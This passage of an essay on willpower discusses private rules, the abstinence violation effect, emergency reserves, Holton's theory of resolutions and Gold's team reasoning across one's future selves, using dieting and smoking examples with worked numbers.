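Mowshowitz and the reader who took up flossing both reported success with a private rule, and the reader wrote that it had worked "like a charm". But both chose to tell their stories, and people who tried the method and failed had less reason to write about it. Another of Mowshowitz's readers doubted that TDT had anything to do with his success. This reader thought the method worked because it had Mowshowitz picture how he would feel today if he had never eaten the knots, which made a distant benefit concrete. If so, a dieter can use the same trick without believing anything about her later choices.

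The strong reading is hard to adopt as a rule mainly because it requires believing something that most people have plenty of evidence against. Anyone who has broken a diet knows that refusing cake once did not guarantee refusing it later. An exaggerated belief might still be useful, like the clock set ten minutes fast, but someone who knows the clock is fast tends to subtract the ten minutes. To keep believing the clock, she would need the self-deception that alkjash objected to.

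### After a lapse

The belief can also do harm when it fails to prevent a lapse, as in the example of the missed gym visit. The commenter who gave that example, under *TDT for Humans*, wrote that putting so much weight on every act can become "psychologically crushing" and make decisions agonizing. After one bad decision, a strict believer must conclude either that she was wrong about the strong reading or that she will keep failing. The commenter compared the second conclusion to the all-or-nothing thinking common in depression. On the weak reading, a lapse is a limited setback, like the drop from 90% to 81% in the causal model.

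How people respond to a lapse can matter more than how often they lapse. Suppose Ann and Beth each pass the office doughnuts on 250 mornings in a year. Ann has an absolute rule against eating them. Each morning she has a 1% chance of breaking it, and once she does, she gives up for the rest of the year. On average she refuses about 91 doughnuts. Beth slips on 5% of mornings but doesn't give up, and she refuses about 238. Beth would have to slip on nearly two mornings out of three to do as badly as Ann.

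Psychologists call what happens to Ann the abstinence violation effect. After a period of success, a person who gives in once suddenly feels much less able to resist the next temptation. Researchers have described this in drinkers, smokers, dieters and binge eaters. The substance itself need not cause it. In 1977, Maisto, Lauerman and Adesso reported that craving depended on whether people believed they had drunk alcohol, not on whether they had. Herman and Mack found a similar pattern with food in 1975, when they gave women a milkshake before an ice cream tasting. Women who did not usually restrict their eating ate less ice cream than they would have without the milkshake, but those who usually dieted ate more, apparently because they felt they had already broken their diet for the day.

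Some people who give up after a lapse may be right that they are losing control, since a strong craving could cause both the lapse and the loss of confidence. But that can't explain the results of the alcohol and milkshake experiments, because the experimenters decided who would drink what. These results suggest that a lapse does more harm to people who have staked something on not lapsing.

One remedy is to build the exceptions into the rule. Marissa Sharif and Suzanne Shu call such exceptions emergency reserves. In their 2017 experiment, people could earn a bonus by doing a tedious online task on enough days of the week. Some had to do it on all seven days, some on five, and others had a goal of seven days but could skip two in an emergency. About half of the people with emergency days earned the bonus, compared with about a quarter of those with the five-day goal and a fifth of those with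 the seven-day goal. People with emergency days needed to work on only five days, the same as the five-day group, so their advantage must have come from how they thought about the days. Sharif and Shu's explanation is that people are reluctant to use a reserve but do not feel that they have failed when they do.

Mowshowitz's diet worked in a similar way. He weighed himself every day and compared the result with a baseline. When he was well above it, he cut out every meal with more calories than his average, and when he was below it, he lowered the baseline and gave himself a chance to cheat a little. He credited his success to always choosing the same way, but his policy allowed exceptions. He set the conditions for them before he was hungry, which matters because an exception made up during a meal is hard to tell from an excuse.

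### Resolving firmly without believing the strong reading

Someone who doubts the strong reading can still make a firm resolution, because a resolution is an intention rather than a prediction. *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* defines it as an intention meant to defeat the contrary inclinations a person expects to have. Holton thinks a smoker can keep her resolution even if she doubts Necessary, the claim that she will never give up smoking if she accepts this cigarette, although believing it would motivate her strongly. She does need some confidence in Effective, the claim that she will give up for good if she refuses this one, because without any she would have little reason to make the effort. The weak reading allows her some confidence, though perhaps not much.

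On Holton's account, she keeps a resolution mainly by refusing to reconsider it, where reconsidering means suspending the resolution and weighing the options again. She can still remind herself of what she resolved and why, as long as she treats the matter as closed. Holton draws on experiments by the psychologist Walter Mischel, in which young children could have one cookie whenever they rang a bell, or two if they waited for an adult to come in. Children who could see either the single cookie or the two they were waiting for did far worse. Those who managed to wait covered their eyes, sang, napped (in one case) or made up games.

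This is a problem for anyone trying to apply TDT while standing outside a pizza shop, because working out the value of every analogous choice with the garlic knots a few feet away is a way of reconsidering. Holton cites a study by Karniol and Miller in which people who focused on the benefits of holding out became more likely to give in when the two rewards were roughly similar in value. When the reward for holding out was much larger, focusing on it seemed to strengthen their resolve. A believer in the strong reading compares one snack with a lifetime of better health, so thinking about it may well help her. Someone who uses a w of 0.01 will often find the two sides much closer, and she may be better off not doing the calculation then.

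Until eight hours before the 4 becomes available, the woman in the example prefers the 10, even if she gives the later choices no weight. If she resolves during that time to wait for the 10 and doesn't reopen the question, she gets it. A low carry-over weight is a problem only if she reconsiders.

Holton asks whether it can be rational to refuse to reconsider a resolution. He imagines a young, healthy smoker who wants to give up soon and would enjoy this morning's cigarette. If she has resolved to stop next week, she has no reason to refuse it, but if she has resolved to stop today, she does. She seems to have created a reason just by making a resolution, which nobody should be able to do. Holton answers that the resolution gives her a reason not to reopen the question, which is different from a reason to refuse the cigarette. If she does reopen it, the resolution is only one consideration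 among many, and she may reasonably decide to smoke. He defends the habit of not reconsidering by arguing that people who have it generally do better, though he admits he has not examined whether this is so. But someone who has resolved to go without water for two days, just to see what it is like, would be stubborn to persist once the thirst became severe.

The evidence for part of this account has weakened. Holton compared willpower to a muscle because, in a series of experiments, people who had just resisted one temptation gave up sooner on the next task. Later attempts to repeat these experiments found a small effect or none. But Holton had already noted that the original experiments did not support his proposal about reconsideration, so the proposal is little affected if the original results were wrong.

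### A team of selves over time

In *Guard against temptation*, the philosopher Natalie Gold (2021) argues that it is hard to avoid reconsidering a resolution when a temptation is strong, and that Holton's account gives a person no further means of resisting once she has begun to reconsider. Gold also finds it odd to rely on a resolution without thinking about why it exists. As soon as a person remembers that she resolved not to have a second biscuit, she can infer that she now probably wants one.

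In Gold's example, a woman would like one biscuit with her coffee. Beforehand she ranks one biscuit above none, and none above two, but after the first biscuit she will want another. Decision theorists often treat a person at each moment as a separate agent with her own preferences. On this view, the agent at the start of the coffee break foresees the second biscuit and so eats none. This result is strange because at every moment the woman would rather have one biscuit than none.

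Gold proposes that a person can instead think of herself as a team whose members are her selves at different times. She asks what the person who lasts through all these times should do, rather than what would be best for her as she is now, and then she does her part. After the first biscuit, the best plan for the team is to stop, so she stops. She can recognize that she wants another biscuit without letting that settle what she does. A resolution is then the team's plan, which an earlier self worked out and stored in memory. Remembering it can prompt a later self to think as a member of the team.

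Team reasoning also removes the appeal of the exception. If the woman choosing between 4 and 10 thinks as a person who will live through all five weeks, and cares equally about each of them, she has no reason to discount by the day. Taking the large reward every time gives her 50, making an exception today gives her 44, and taking the small reward every time gives her 20. She therefore waits, and she doesn't have to believe that today's choice settles the others or even makes similar ones more likely.

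The best plan for a team may include some indulgence. Gold contrasts her theory on this point with accounts such as Ainslie's, on which a person's long-term interest requires the same act every time. Suppose a woman will fit into a dress next week only if she skips dessert on five of the next six evenings. Fitting into it is worth 30 to her and each dessert is worth 2, so she does best to have exactly one dessert. Each evening she would like to have it then, so it helps to choose the evening in advance. Say she chooses the first evening, her birthday.

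She now has to skip dessert on all five remaining evenings, and she may doubt that she will. Gold accounts for this doubt with what the game theorist Michael Bacharach called circumspect team reasoning, in which a team member allows for the chance that other members will not do their part. Suppose the woman skips dessert tonight and thinks she has a 90% chance of skipping it on each of the other four evenings. The plan then has about a 66% chance of success and, after subtracting the desserts she expects to miss, is worth about 10.5 more to her than having dessert every evening. If the chance for each evening is only 60%, the plan will probably fail and is worth about 2.9 less to her than having dessert every evening, so she should choose an easier goal.

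The 90% in this calculation is her chance of skipping dessert on another evening, not a carry-over weight, and it could be just as high if tonight's choice had no effect on that evening. When a goal requires a minimum number of refusals, each refusal can matter a great deal because the others are likely to happen anyway. The formula for adding up carry-over weights leaves this out because it gives every refusal a fixed value. A follower of CDT who cares about the goal could do this part of the calculation too. Team reasoning adds a reason to choose the better pattern when she would otherwise expect every evening's self to give in, and would see no point in holding out alone.

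Gold doesn't claim that a person must think this way. It is rational for someone who identifies with her present self to eat the second biscuit. Gold argues that reasoning about how to achieve her aims cannot settle which self she should identify with, because her aims depend on which self she identifies with. The argument that a person does better overall by thinking as a whole person is open to the reply that humanity does better overall if she thinks as a member of humanity. Gold sketches two other reasons for a person to identify with her self over time. The first is that people have projects, such as staying healthy, that make sense only for someone who lasts. The second, which follows Bratman, is that a person may want to govern her own life over time, and this gives her a reason to bring a passing judgment into line with her longer-term plans.

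Gold cites some evidence that how people think of their later selves affects what they choose. In studies by Daniel Bartels and colleagues, people who felt more connected to their future selves were more willing to wait for a larger reward, and experimenters could make people more patient by strengthening that feeling. She concedes that these people may have cared more about their future selves without thinking of them as a team. To tell the two apart, researchers would need situations in which caring about one's later selves and reasoning as a team with them lead to different choices. Goals like the dress could provide such situations, because a woman who cares about her later selves but expects them to eat dessert has no reason to skip it tonight.
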